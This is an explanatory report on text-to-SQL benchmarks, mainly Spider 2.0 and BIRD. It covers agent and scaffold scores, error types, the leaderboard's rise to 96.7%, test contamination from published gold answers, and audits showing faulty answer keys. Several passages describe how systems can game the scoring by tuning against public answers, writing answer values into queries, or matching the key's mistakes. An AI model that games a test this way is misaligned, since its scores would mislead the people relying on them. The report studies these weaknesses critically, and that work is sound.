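| Spider-Agent (many steps) | 13.16 | 12.98 |

Interaction raised the number of questions solved from about 31 to 72 on lite and from 12 to 71 on snow. Even with it, GPT-4o failed on 87% of the questions, so the low scores come from the difficulty of the tasks, not the interactive format.

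How much of the gain is due to interaction alone is harder to tell. Some of the differences between the two methods are part of what interaction means. The agent sees error messages, and it can look up stored values that DAIL-SQL never saw on BigQuery. Others have little to do with it:

- The agent ran at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets the model vary its answers, and DAIL-SQL at 0.
- The agent cost $0.32 per task on average and DAIL-SQL $0.09, so the agent also had more computation to work with.
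- The project website gives the agent's model as the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, while DAIL-SQL's entry names no release.
- An agent on these versions can hand in a table, while DAIL-SQL has to produce a query.

Scores also depend on the agent. In the first version of the paper, Lei and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three agents built for general programming, which solved between 5.70% and 7.91% of the 632 tasks. Spider-Agent solved 10.13% with the same model. Its advantage may come from tools made for databases, though its designers also wrote the benchmark.

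The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of scaffold. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview raised DAIL-SQL's score on lite from 5.68% to 9.51%. On snow, the same change raised Spider-Agent's score from 12.98% to 23.58%, according to the May 2026 copy of the project website. The weaker open models of the time had almost no success, with Llama 3.1 405B solving 2.21% of the full benchmark.

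### Which tasks were hardest

Lei and colleagues broke down the results of their best agent, Spider-Agent with o1-preview, by task features. The table gives success rates in per cent from both versions of the paper, because their figures differ. The comparisons for documents and nested columns leave out the dbt projects.

| Feature of the task | Tasks with it | First version: with / without | Revised version: with / without |
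|---|---|---|---|
| dbt project | 78 | 12.82 / 19.67 | 12.82 / 23.22 |
| External document | 82 | 10.98 / 20.65 | 11.54 / 26.64 |
| Nested columns | 117 | 14.53 / 20.46 | 10.34 / 27.38 |

The number of tasks is from the first version. Each feature goes with a lower score in both versions, so the direction of the difference looks firm, but its size does not. The gap for nested columns grew from 6 points to 17 between versions, and the dbt result rests on only ten solved tasks, so solving one more would add 1.3 points. The features also overlap. For example, the conversion-rate task has both a nested column and a document, and the breakdown doesn't show which made it hard.

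The dbt tasks are the closest to data engineers' daily work. To make each one, the annotators took a project, checked that it ran, and deleted one to three of its chains of queries. In an example based on Salesforce, which many companies use to keep their sales records, the request begins "I need a daily report on key sales activities". The project's configuration files list the columns that the finished table must have. The agent has to find those files, write the missing queries, run the whole project and inspect the new tables.

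The o1-preview agent managed this for the sales report but failed on a project that sorts customers by changes in their monthly payments. The project defined its categories in a text file, which the agent never opened. The agent wrote a sensible query with its own categories, such as "Expansion" and "Churn". An experienced analyst new to the company might have made the same mistake.

On tasks with external documents, the agent usually found and read the file. Lei and colleagues report that it often had the right strategy and explored the database well, but failed to turn complicated written rules into SQL. In BIRD, a rule is usually a one-line hint, but in Spider 2.0 it can be a page-long table that sorts web traffic into 18 channels, each with its own list of websites and text patterns.

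An unfamiliar SQL dialect was probably not the main obstacle. In the first version, the agent solved 24.07% of the BigQuery tasks, 20.74% of the SQLite tasks and 7.14% of the Snowflake tasks. The SQLite score was low even though Spider and BIRD also use SQLite. Snowflake may be a special case. On the same 180 questions, the success rate was 12.78% on BigQuery and 6.6% on Snowflake, but this is only weak evidence because the difference is 23 questions against about 12. GPT-4o's agent solved only one fewer question on Spider 2.0-snow than on Spider 2.0-lite, although the move to Snowflake changed the dialect for 349 of the questions.

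Longer queries were harder. The agent solved only 28.12% of the tasks whose gold query has fewer than 80 tokens, and 10.36% of those with 160 or more. The number of tables a query had to join made no clear difference to the success rate.

### What went wrong

The team sorted 300 randomly chosen examples from both the agents and the single-query methods by type of error. The largest group, at 35.5% of the total, was errors in the analysis itself. These were failures to plan a query with several stages (17.7%), wrong or missing dialect-specific functions (10.3%), and faulty calculations (7.5%).

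Some errors would not have been apparent to someone reading the output. In one of the calculation errors, the model had to divide taxi trips into equal groups by duration but divided them by the number of trips. In one of the planning errors, it ranked results by the number of users when the question was about the share of users who came back.

Wrong choices of tables or columns make up 27.6% of errors. This is less than one might expect for databases with 800 columns, and less than Li and colleagues found for ChatGPT on BIRD, though the two teams sorted errors differently. Faulty connections between tables make up 8.3%. Many BigQuery databases don't record which columns link one table to another, so the model has to guess from names and descriptions. The remaining 29% or so includes wrong filters, misread documents, prompts that were too long and SQL that would not run.

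Lei and colleagues then gave the model some of the information it seemed to lack. In one oracle setting, they put the documentation for the functions each answer requires in the prompt. In another, they supplied a written reference plan explaining how to build the query step by step. The scores below are DAIL-SQL's on Spider 2.0-lite, in per cent.

| Help supplied | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
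| None | 5.68 | 9.51 |
| Documentation of the needed functions | 5.85 | 9.51 |
| Step-by-step plan | 8.78 | 12.60 |

Although 10.3% of errors involve dialect functions, the function documentation helped GPT-4o with about one more question and o1-preview with none. An example suggests why. To measure how far a hurricane had travelled, a model subtracted one longitude and latitude from the next, even though BigQuery has a function that returns the distance in metres. The model probably knew the function existed but did not see that it applied. If most of the function errors are like this, documentation won't prevent them.

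The plan helped more, and each model answered about 17 more questions correctly with it. But the plan contains far more information than any user would give, and o1-preview still failed on 87% of the questions with it. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score only slightly, from 5.68% to 6.76%.

These experiments do not settle the main cause of the failures. The plan already supplies most of the steps, so the remaining difficulty was presumably finding the right columns in a very long prompt and writing a long query without mistakes and without running it. Faulty gold queries must account for some of the other failures. In a conference talk in April 2025, Lei and colleagues listed schemas too long to search as the first reason for the failures, followed by agents that are poor at exploring the database and fixing their mistakes.

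### How far the word "enterprise" fits

Lei and colleagues call their tasks "real-world enterprise" work, and the description mostly fits the databases. Many companies have the same Google Analytics tables as the conversion-rate task, and Salesforce's tables are just as common. The tables are large and nested, new ones are added every day, and the benchmark uses several SQL dialects, as many companies do.

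Spider 2.0's annotators wrote the questions from finished queries, so every question has an answer in the data. On lite and snow, they also took care to state every condition. For a question about taxi passengers who left no tip, the lite version specifies that the passenger count must be above zero, the drop-off must come after the pick-up, and six other amounts, from the trip distance to the total charge, can't be negative. People in companies usually leave such conditions out, because their colleagues know them or because they have never thought about them.

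When a Spider 2.0 task needs an external document, the right one is in the folder, with no older version that gives a different definition. The other 87% of tasks need no document. Spider 2.0 therefore tests little of what makes the shop owner's question hard, which is that nobody has written down the definition. Secret company knowledge can't explain its low early scores, since the data is public and hardly any of the knowledge is missing.

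The benchmark is also less stable than a private copy would be, because the data is public and much of it is live. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* attributes most of the failures its team found on snow to causes unrelated to a system's reasoning, such as changing data, withdrawn datasets and ambiguous questions.

Using public sources can also make the test easier. Google publishes a description of its analytics tables, so a model can learn their layout in training. The team rewrote examples to keep models from reciting published queries, but by its own count 58% of the examples kept their original meaning. This exposure can't have helped models much in 2024, or their scores would have been higher.

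Test-set contamination may matter more for later models. BIRD's organisers keep their test set secret, but the Spider 2.0 team released all of its questions and gold answers on 24 December 2024, along with a few of the gold queries. Two weeks later the team asked developers not to train their models on those queries.

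## How Spider 2.0 scores rose from 24% to 90%

By September 2026 the best system on Spider 2.0-snow solved nearly every question. The table shows some of the scores up to then, each converted to the number of questions solved out of 547.

| Date | System | Score | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Spider-Agent with o1-preview | 23.58% | 129 |
| February 2025 | ReFoRCE with o1-preview | 31.26% | 171 |
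| By May 2026 | ReFoRCE with o3 | 62.89% | 344 |
| May 2026 | Native mini | 90.31% | 494 |
| 24 September 2026 | best entry | 96.7% | about 529 |

The September figure comes from *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), which quotes it while introducing a different benchmark. The other scores are from Lei and colleagues' website as of 31 May 2026. ReFoRCE is a scaffold from a university and industry team, and Native mini is an entry from the company Native. Better models and scaffolds both contributed to the rise, but some of it almost certainly comes from changes to the test.

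### ReFoRCE, step by step

ReFoRCE is one of the few high entries with a paper behind it. Deng, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *ReFoRCE*, start from a weakness of agents like Spider-Agent, which choose their own next step. In long prompts such agents lose sight of their instructions, and they use up many steps on syntax errors and wrong data types. ReFoRCE therefore fixes the order of the work. On a question like the conversion-rate task it would go like this:

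1. **Compress the schema.** One Google Analytics database holds a year of visits in one table per day. The description of each table takes up more than 150 KB, or over 50 MB for the year, which no model can read. ReFoRCE groups tables with similar names, keeps one full description per group and lists only the names of the others. If the prompt is still too long, the model picks the relevant tables.
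2. **Settle the format of the answer.** Before it writes any SQL, the model notes which columns and how many rows the answer should have. The program repeats this note in later prompts.
3. **Explore the columns.** The model writes more than ten small queries that fetch the different values in columns that look useful. Here they would show what the shop's web addresses look like. If a query fails, the model corrects it, because the others are likely to contain the same mistake.
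4. **Refine the query.** The model writes the full query, sees the result and revises. It stops when the same plausible result has come back twice. An empty result, or a column with nothing but zeros, counts as a failure. After a set number of rounds the program gives up and returns nothing.
5. **Take hard cases apart.** If no query survives, the model writes it as a chain of named intermediate tables, like `page_views` and `labelled` in the conversion-rate query, and checks each one in turn.
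6. **Vote.** Several copies of the whole process run in parallel, and the program compares their results to find the likeliest answer.

*EviLink* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system that votes earlier and explores columns only when no result has a clear lead.

In step 4, Deng and colleagues accept a considerable number of empty answers so that the remaining ones are more reliable. This caution earns no credit on the benchmark, although a company would benefit from it. Step 2 is partly adapted to the benchmark. Spider 2.0's scoring rule doesn't penalize extra columns, so the model adds one when it is unsure, such as a copy number next to the barcodes that the question asked for.

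Compression works so well because much of the benchmark's size comes from repetition. Tomitsuka and colleagues compared the descriptions of 13,022 tables in Spider 2.0-snow and found only 2,599 different structures, with a median of 11 per database. If daily copies of a table count as one, 69% of the questions need at most two tables. But a company's central database may record a single order or payment in ten or more different tables, and grouping tables with similar names would not reduce that number.

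### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

Fifteen entries on the May 2026 leaderboard use Spider-Agent, the benchmark team's own scaffold. Their scores run from 5.48% with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small open model, to 31.08% with Qwen3-Coder. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 score 15.54%, 24.50% and 25.78%. A team at Amazon's cloud business scored 19.01% with Spider-Agent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 15.54% on the leaderboard, so differences of a few points mean little.

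The differences are larger when the model stays the same and the scaffold changes. These scores are in per cent:

| Model | In Spider-Agent | In other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 23.58 | ReFoRCE 31.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78 | ReFoRCE 38.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78 | Chat2DB-Agent 38.39, WindAgent 61.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55 | AutoLink 54.84, DSR-SQL 63.80 |

By these figures, a better scaffold raises scores by 8 to 53 points. These gains are probably overestimates, because the older entries seem to have kept scores from a faulty version of the scoring code.

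Lei and colleagues repaired that code on 29 October 2025, according to the notes in their repository, although the website gives the year as 2024, before the benchmark came out. The team then updated the entries it considered affected. But ReFoRCE with o1-preview still has 31.26%, the same score as in the February 2025 paper, and Spider-Agent with GPT-4o still has the 12.98% from the benchmark's own paper.

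The repaired code also appears to accept many more answers. According to *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026), ReFoRCE with o3 scored 37% on Spider 2.0-lite on 22 May 2025. A year later its score on snow was 62.89%. With o1-preview, ReFoRCE's scores on lite and snow had been less than a point apart, so the difference between the two versions is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points. A change in scoring would also explain why DeepSeek-V3 beats o1-preview in ReFoRCE but trails it by 15 points in Spider-Agent. In July 2025 the team also changed some snow questions to remove ambiguities, which may have raised scores further. The 23.58% at the top of the first table would probably be higher under today's rules, and the real improvement is smaller than the rise on the leaderboard.

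Comparisons are cleaner when one team runs every system under the same scoring. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* rewrote snow questions into 465 tasks in which the query has to call a language model, for instance to sort reviews by type of complaint. Ten models in Spider-Agent, a simple scaffold, scored between 44.9% and 70.3%, a range of about 25 points. More elaborate scaffolds did not improve on it: Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% in Spider-Agent, 68.6% in AutoLink, 68.5% in ReFoRCE and 62.2% in DSR-SQL. However, these tasks state what the query should do more precisely than the originals, which may leave less for a scaffold to find out.

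The choice of scaffold still affects scores when the schema is very large. In *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases*, Liu, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran three scaffolds with DeepSeek-V3.2 on Spider 2.0-Snow databases with more than 5,000 columns. ReFoRCE scored 16.1% and AutoLink scored 19.6%. Apex-SQL, which checks its guesses about each table against the stored data, scored 43.7%.

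Scaffolds seem to have helped early 2025 models a great deal, but they help a strong 2026 model less, at least when it can explore the database by itself.

### Plain models score far lower

Liu and colleagues also gave models the full schema in one prompt, with no chance to explore. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.8% on snow's small databases and 12.6% on the medium ones. It scored 0% on the largest, whose schemas average 2.6 million tokens, too long for any model tested. Grouping similar tables, much as ReFoRCE does, cut those prompts to about 100,000 tokens. That change alone raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 0% to 11.6%, so most of the difficulty remained.

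Zheng and colleagues tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 517 of the snow questions. After a separate linking step chose the columns, the model wrote three drafts of each query and revised each draft up to three times after running it. A vote then decided the final query. The model solved 39.07% of the questions with EviLink, the team's own linking method, and 32.69% with the linking step from ReFoRCE but not the rest of that system.

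For 93% of the questions, EviLink kept every column that the reference query uses. So in more than half of all the questions, the model had the columns it needed and still returned a wrong result. Better schema linking can't do much about those failures.

The evidence is thinner for the strongest models. *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a table on the website of the vendor Interfaze, lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 50.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 46.7% as of August 2026. Interfaze ranks its own product first, at 52.9%, so the comparison is not neutral, but the company had no reason to understate its own score.

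By contrast, an entry from the payments company Paytm reached 82.63% on snow with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than Sonnet 5. Lite and snow differ in dialect but share most of their questions. Either the scaffold adds some 30 points, far more than scaffolds did on Spider 2.0-AIFunc, or the leading entries benefit from something that plain models lack, perhaps familiarity with the questions.

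### What entrants can see in advance

Lei and colleagues released Spider 2.0's questions in December 2024, so entrants can study them in advance, which they can't do with BIRD's secret test set. It is less clear how many of the answers they released. They announced on their website the release of "all examples and gold answers", but the instructions in an August 2026 copy of their code repository describe the published answers as partial. Other researchers' work fits the website's account. Zheng and colleagues used official answer files when they tried to construct a query for each of the 547 snow questions, and *HybridResearcher* (2026) describes a test that compares results with the official answers on all 135 SQLite questions in lite.

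Gold queries are scarcer. Zheng and colleagues found 120 for Spider 2.0-Snow in their copy of the benchmark. Tomitsuka and colleagues counted 276 in the version of 12 August 2026, enough for about half of the questions.

Zheng and colleagues showed how much it helps to have the official answers. They needed a reference query for every question, so they gave a coding agent the question, schema, documents and official answer, and let it try until its query passed the official scoring. They did not let it write answer values into the SQL. Together with the published gold queries, its 1,079 attempts gave them a passing query for 517 of the 547 questions (94.5%). After checks for faults such as hard-coded values and skipped lookups, a first review still flagged 49 questions.

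The agent could see what it had to produce, so its 94.5% score did not measure its ability. But anyone who tunes a system against the public answers is in a similar position, and 94.5% lies between the top scores of May and September. The best entry in September passed at least 12 questions for which Zheng and colleagues had found no working query. A longer time limit might explain some of these, because 18 of their 30 failures came from timeouts or unavailable data. Later changes to the accepted answers might explain others.

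Outright copying would also be easy, because the official script only compares results. Emergence AI changed the script in *Spider2-E*, its corrected version of the snow questions, to reject queries with the answers written into them. It also replaced some official results that a correct query can no longer reproduce on the live data. None of this shows that a leading entrant cheated. The more ordinary risk is that developers keep adjusting their prompts until the system gets right the questions it had gotten wrong. After enough rounds, the score may overstate how well the system would do on questions other than these 547.

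Entrants can fairly prepare notes about the benchmark's 152 databases beforehand, since a company installing a text-to-SQL system would do the same for its own. But entrants can write those notes with the questions in front of them, and 54 of the databases have only one question each.

The names of the right tables are public as well. Lei and colleagues published them for lite and snow in April 2025 to make testing quicker. In a database with hundreds of tables, the names help a lot because they narrow the search to one or two. Entrants who use them must say so, and their runs are marked and don't count in the ranking. The rule depends on entrants disclosing what they used.

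Most leading entries have no paper on record that outsiders could use to judge their results. The highest entry on the May 2026 leaderboard that cites a paper is DSR-SQL with DeepSeek-R1, at 63.80%. The 12 entries above it include systems from AT&T, ByteDance, Ant Group and Bloomberg. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of agentic systems published in August 2026, has no table for Spider 2.0 because the systems it covers had not published directly comparable scores. The published evidence supports a score of about 63% on snow. The scores above 80% are real results on the benchmark, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that performance would carry over to a new database with new questions.

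### The dbt tasks

The 68 dbt tasks that replaced the full benchmark in May 2025 form a separate track. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reported that its Databao Agent ranked first on that track as of February 2026.

A lucky match is less likely on this track than on a single question, because the output is a set of finished tables. The leaked answers may also be less of a problem, because the December 2024 release came before this track existed and the repository describes its answers as only partly public. But each task is worth 1.5 points, so one or two tasks can decide a narrow lead. First place also doesn't show how many of the 68 tasks an agent solved, and the score would not be comparable with o1-preview's 12.82% from 2024, which came from a set of 78 dbt tasks.

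## Audits of the answer keys

Every score on Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0 depends on the gold queries being right. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) reports that five wrong gold queries affected seven (0.7%) of Spider's development questions, which researchers use for their own tests. One question asked for airlines with at least ten flights, and its gold query left out airlines with exactly ten. Three graduate students reviewed the same questions for *GBV-SQL* (2025) and found 245 errors, almost one for every four questions. They probably looked harder and also counted more kinds of fault, such as stray spaces in a flight database that make many of its gold queries fail.

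Jin and Zhu cite two earlier audits of BIRD. SQL experts at the company Arcwise found errors in 161 of the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the development questions, and an academic team found errors in 49% of BIRD's finance questions. Jin and Zhu audited Mini-Dev again and found errors in 263 questions. They also found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose gold queries were public at the time.

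### Four kinds of fault

Jin and Zhu treat a question as faulty if its gold query gets something wrong or if the question itself can't be answered in only one way. They distinguish four types:

| Type of fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | The question excludes the boundary values, but `BETWEEN` includes them | 77 | 37 |
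| The query misreads the data or the schema | A join repeats rows, and the query counts the repeats | 152 | 44 |
| The query or the hint relies on wrong knowledge of the field | Formula 1 drivers who finished a lap behind the leader don't count as finishers | 28 | 9 |
| The question has several reasonable readings | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| At least one fault | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

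The counts add up to more than the totals because one question can have several faults. Misread data is the most common fault in both benchmarks and the hardest to notice from the query text, since the annotator has to know what the rows look like.

### An agent proposes, people decide

The audit had three steps.

1. **Automatic check.** Jin and Zhu built an agent called SAR-Agent on OpenAI's o3 model. It receives the question, any hint, the gold query and the table descriptions. It then runs small queries on the database, up to 30 rounds of them, and writes a report on what it thinks is wrong.
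2. **Human check.** Two of the paper's authors independently checked every report of a fault, by running queries themselves and looking up facts from the field. All four authors discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.
3. **Search for repeats.** When a fault looked like a habit of the annotators, the team checked other questions about the same database. For BIRD they also added the faults on Arcwise's list.

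A BIRD question about a trading-card game illustrates the first step. The question is what percentage of the cards without a power value are in French. The agent counted 31,053 cards without power. It joined them to the table of translations, as the gold query does, and got 128,569 rows, because a card appears once for every language. It then found that 14,892 of the cards have a French version, so the right answer is 14,892 divided by 31,053, or about 48%. The gold query divides by the repeated rows and returns about 13%.

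The agent flagged 274 BIRD questions, and the authors confirmed 228 of them. It missed 23 of the faults that Arcwise had found, and the search for repeats found another 12. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the authors confirmed 70 of 79 flagged questions and found six more. Running the agent cost $0.44 per question on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow, which is cheap compared with the hours of expert work behind the original keys.

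### K-12 and a misplaced weather report

One faulty BIRD question asks for the state special schools with the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. Its hint explains that state special schools have `DOC = 31` and that grades 1 through 12 "means K-12". The gold query, with shorter table names, is:

```sql
SELECT s.School
FROM frpm AS f
JOIN schools AS s ON f.CDSCode = s.CDSCode
WHERE s.DOC = 31
ORDER BY f."Enrollment (K-12)" DESC
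LIMIT 1;
```

In American usage, K-12 includes kindergarten, the year before first grade. Suppose one school has 300 pupils, 60 of them in kindergarten, and another has 290, 10 of them in kindergarten. The second school has more pupils in grades 1 to 12 (280 against 240), but the query returns the first. An analyst who knows American schools would object to the hint, but a system that follows it is marked correct.

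The faulty question from Spider 2.0-Snow asks for daily weather summaries for July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a spot in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. The gold query picks out the nearby weather data with this condition, slightly shortened:

```sql
ST_DWITHIN(area, ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5), 5000)
```

`ST_DWITHIN` checks whether two places lie within a given distance, here 5,000 metres. Snowflake's `ST_POINT` expects the longitude first. The annotators who wrote the answer key put the latitude first, as people usually do with coordinates, so the query fetches the weather at latitude 51.5 and longitude 26.75, in north-western Ukraine. It runs without an error and returns temperatures that look reasonable for July.

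The two faults have opposite effects on a score. On the schools question, the hint leads a system to repeat the annotators' mistake and get credit for a wrong answer. On the weather question, a system that puts the coordinates in the right order gets no credit if the stored answer comes from the faulty query.

### How much to read into 52.8% and 62.8%

Some of the faults would not matter to a user. When a question asks for a driver without specifying name or ID number, most people would accept either. Jin and Zhu count such questions as faulty because a scoring script accepts only one. Even if we exclude every ambiguous question, at least 185 BIRD questions (37%) and 58 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (48%) have some other fault.

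The Spider 2.0-Snow error rate covers only 121 of 547 questions, because Lei and colleagues had published no gold queries for the rest. It is unknown whether the published queries are better or worse than average. The rate also applies to the answer key as of 20 August 2025. The Spider 2.0 team revised the gold queries on 29 October, so the rate is probably lower now, but measuring the change would require repeating the audit.

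The auditors were also judging with a tool they had built and wanted to promote. I don't think this undermines the result, because they rejected 46 of the 274 faults the agent reported in BIRD, and other teams had already independently found faults in a third to a half of the questions they checked. The audit could also have missed faults, because people looked closely only at questions that the agent or Arcwise had flagged or that resembled a flagged one.

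### Sixteen agents on a corrected key

A faulty key would matter less if it lowered every system's score by the same amount, because the ranking would not change. Jin and Zhu tested this on 100 randomly chosen BIRD development questions. They corrected 48 of them, changing the gold query in 41, the question in 19, the hint in 17 and the data in six, often more than one of these. They then ran 16 open-source agents from BIRD's leaderboard on the original and corrected versions.

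The table shows seven of the 16. Scores are execution accuracy in per cent, and each point is one of the 100 questions.

| Agent | Original key | Corrected key | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 71 | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 69 | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 66 | 68 | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 81 | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 62 | 81 | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 75 | 14 | 5 |
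| CodeS-15B | 56 | 52 | 15 | 16 |

Twelve agents improved and four got worse. Relative changes ranged from −7% for CodeS-15B to +31% for CHESS. The average score rose from 62 to 70.5, so the old key understated the agents' accuracy on average.

Jin and Zhu looked into why CHESS and CodeS-15B moved in opposite directions. For 12 of the questions CHESS gained, they had corrected only the gold query. In 11 of these, the query CHESS had written for the original test matched the corrected key, so its answer had been right from the start. In five cases the annotators had forgotten `DISTINCT` inside a count. CodeS-15B lost two questions because it had left out `DISTINCT` as the annotators had. Its developers trained it on text-to-SQL data, whereas CHESS uses GPT-4o without such training. It seems likely that CodeS-15B had learned some of the annotators' habits, as did the model that Zhu and Choi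 trained on BIRD's uncorrected questions.

Jin and Zhu compared whole rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original questions agreed well with the ranking on all the development questions (0.85), so the sample was fairly typical. It agreed only weakly with the ranking on the corrected questions (0.32).

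The 0.32 is a rough figure because, with only 16 agents, the data would fit anything from a slight reversal to a fairly strong agreement. Many of the agents started within a few points of each other, so two or three questions were enough to move one several places. Contextual-SQL's drop from 73 to 71 means nothing by itself, even though it cost the agent first place. CHESS, GenaSQL and MAC-SQL each gained 17 to 19 questions, which is too many to attribute to chance.

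The new ranking also depends on which errors one corrects. When Jin and Zhu repaired only the gold queries and left the unclear questions and wrong hints alone, their ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one. CHESS came first in every corrected version, although the original ranking had placed six agents above it.

### Wrong queries that pass

Even a perfect gold query can give credit to a wrong answer, because the script compares results on one particular set of data. The shop from the beginning of the report shows how. The owner asks who has spent more than 50 in total, and a system writes:

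```sql
SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE amount > 50;
```

This query finds customers who placed an order above 50. In the shop's table it returns Ben and Eva but misses Ana, who spent 65 over two orders. If Ana had placed only one of her orders, the wrong query would return the same result as the right one, and the system's answer would be marked correct.

*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports this mistake in real BIRD results, with 100,000 as the threshold. To catch such mistakes, its program builds small databases designed so that different queries return different results. It breaks a query into its operations and lists the possible outcomes of each. For a query that finds players under 25 with a rating above 8, a player can be too old, or young enough but without a rating above 8. The program uses a constraint solver, software that finds values meeting a list of conditions,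 to create players for each case. It then runs both queries on the new data and checks whether their results still match.

Chen and colleagues applied this to the queries that a 2023 system had written for BIRD's 1,534 development questions. The results differed from those of the gold queries in 50.3% of cases on BIRD's own databases (1.7 GB) and in 59.5% on the generated databases (88 MB). The team checked by hand the cases where the two sets of databases disagreed, and found that 180 wrong queries had passed on BIRD's data and 41 on the generated data. In one typical case, a query sorts players by rating and takes the first, which misses a player if two share the top rating. The error stays hidden unless the test data contains such a tie.

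*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter check to ten systems from BIRD's leaderboard. The tool searches for a database, with up to five rows per table, on which the system's query and the gold query give different results. It then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. When only queries for which it found no such database were counted as correct, the systems' scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. The top system dropped from 71.32% to 58.80% and from first place to third.

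The lower scores understate the systems' real accuracy. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the top system's queries that had passed BIRD's test and failed theirs. The system was at fault in 13, the question was ambiguous in 5, and the gold query was wrong in 32. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold query includes the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, meant to exclude patients whose result is either of two normal values. SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes only the first value. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from the gold query, but they passed BIRD's test because the faulty condition happens to return the right date of birth on BIRD's data.

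A difference between two queries doesn't always matter, either. In an example from a second *ParSEval* paper by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), the question is how many schools a county has. The gold query counts school names and the system's query counts school codes. SQL skips empty cells when it counts a column, so the results differ only if a school's name is missing, and in that case the system's query is arguably the better one. The newer version of the program therefore lets users choose which assumptions to make about the data.

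Whether two queries are equivalent can also depend on the database product. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) compares two ways of computing an average age, `AVG(age)` and `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)`. For two employees aged 20 and 21, both return 20.5 in MySQL, but in SQLite and PostgreSQL the second returns 20 because dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction. The same query can therefore be right in one company's database and wrong in another's. The paper's tool doesn't need such rules built in, because it runs both queries in the actual product on randomly generated data. It takes 0.12 seconds per pair on average, fast enough for a benchmark to run it on every answer.

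### Right queries that fail

The opposite mistake happens when a question has several good answers and the key contains only one. On Spider in 2022, *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* put the share of answers wrongly failed for this reason at about 4.8%. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give the example of a request for a list of customers, which a system could answer with names, ID numbers or both. Two acceptable queries can also return results that differ in the last decimal because they round at different points, or that have rows and columns swapped.

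Their toolkit handles this by letting each question have several gold queries and taking the best match. It also reports execution accuracy in four variants:

- The strict one requires the same result, in the same order if the question calls for one.
- The "non-empty" one does the same but gives no credit when both results are empty. If the shop owner asks who ordered in 2019, nearly any wrong query will also return nothing and so match the gold result.
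- The "subset" one also allows missing or extra columns.
- The BIRD one follows BIRD's own rules and ignores order and repeated rows.

A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless its source specifies the rule. Where the rules disagree, the toolkit can have a language model read the question and both results and assign a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. This catches correct answers that the rules don't cover, but it also makes the score depend on another model's judgement.

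### How a system can score 90% on a faulty key

Jin and Zhu found faulty gold queries for 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions they checked, or 62.8%. The best entry in September 2026 scored 96.7%, which is hard to reconcile with that fault rate. It failed only about 18 of the 547 questions. Even if all 18 failures were among those 76, the system passed at least 58 questions that had a faulty gold query in August 2025.

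The October 2025 repairs must explain some of this. Lei and colleagues revised the gold queries and the scoring at the same time, and both changes could turn failures into passes. However, an earlier repair gives reason for caution. In July 2025 the team reworded 71 of the 121 questions to make them clearer. According to Jin and Zhu, this reduced the share of faulty questions only from 66.1% to 62.8%, and it added new errors to six of the reworded questions. One of the revised questions asks for a percentage of motorcyclist deaths but now gives a formula that divides deaths by collisions, so the result could exceed 100% if some collisions kill more than one rider.

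Scoring also depends on more than the gold queries, because the script compares a system's output with stored result tables. Emergence AI counted 1,544 of these for the 547 questions, nearly three per question. If a question has two reasonable readings and the key contains a table for each, a system can pass with either, even though Jin and Zhu would call the question faulty. This probably applies to many of the 18 ambiguous questions. The additional tables could also compensate for other faults if they are correct, but nobody has audited them.

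Other faults, such as the one involving the patient's date of birth, make no difference on the data at hand. Jin and Zhu's re-test gives a rough idea of how common these are. They corrected 48 questions, but on average the verdict on an agent's answer changed between right and wrong on only about 24 of them. The unchanged questions include some that the agent got wrong both times.

The remaining explanation is that a system can match the key's mistakes. Sometimes the benchmark itself causes this, as with the K-12 hint. On Spider 2.0-Snow, developers can also look at the published answers. For seven of the 121 questions, the gold query removes quotation marks from the results, although nothing in the question requires this. A developer who notices that correct answers keep failing will add an instruction to remove the marks, which raises the score by up to seven questions without making the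 system any better at answering them.

The weather question would make a good test because, if its stored result still comes from the swapped coordinates, a system can pass only by reporting the weather in Ukraine. Anyone with the systems' queries could check this quickly, but few people have them. Klopfenstein and colleagues wanted to test the leading Spider 2.0 entries but could not get their queries, because most of the entries are closed.

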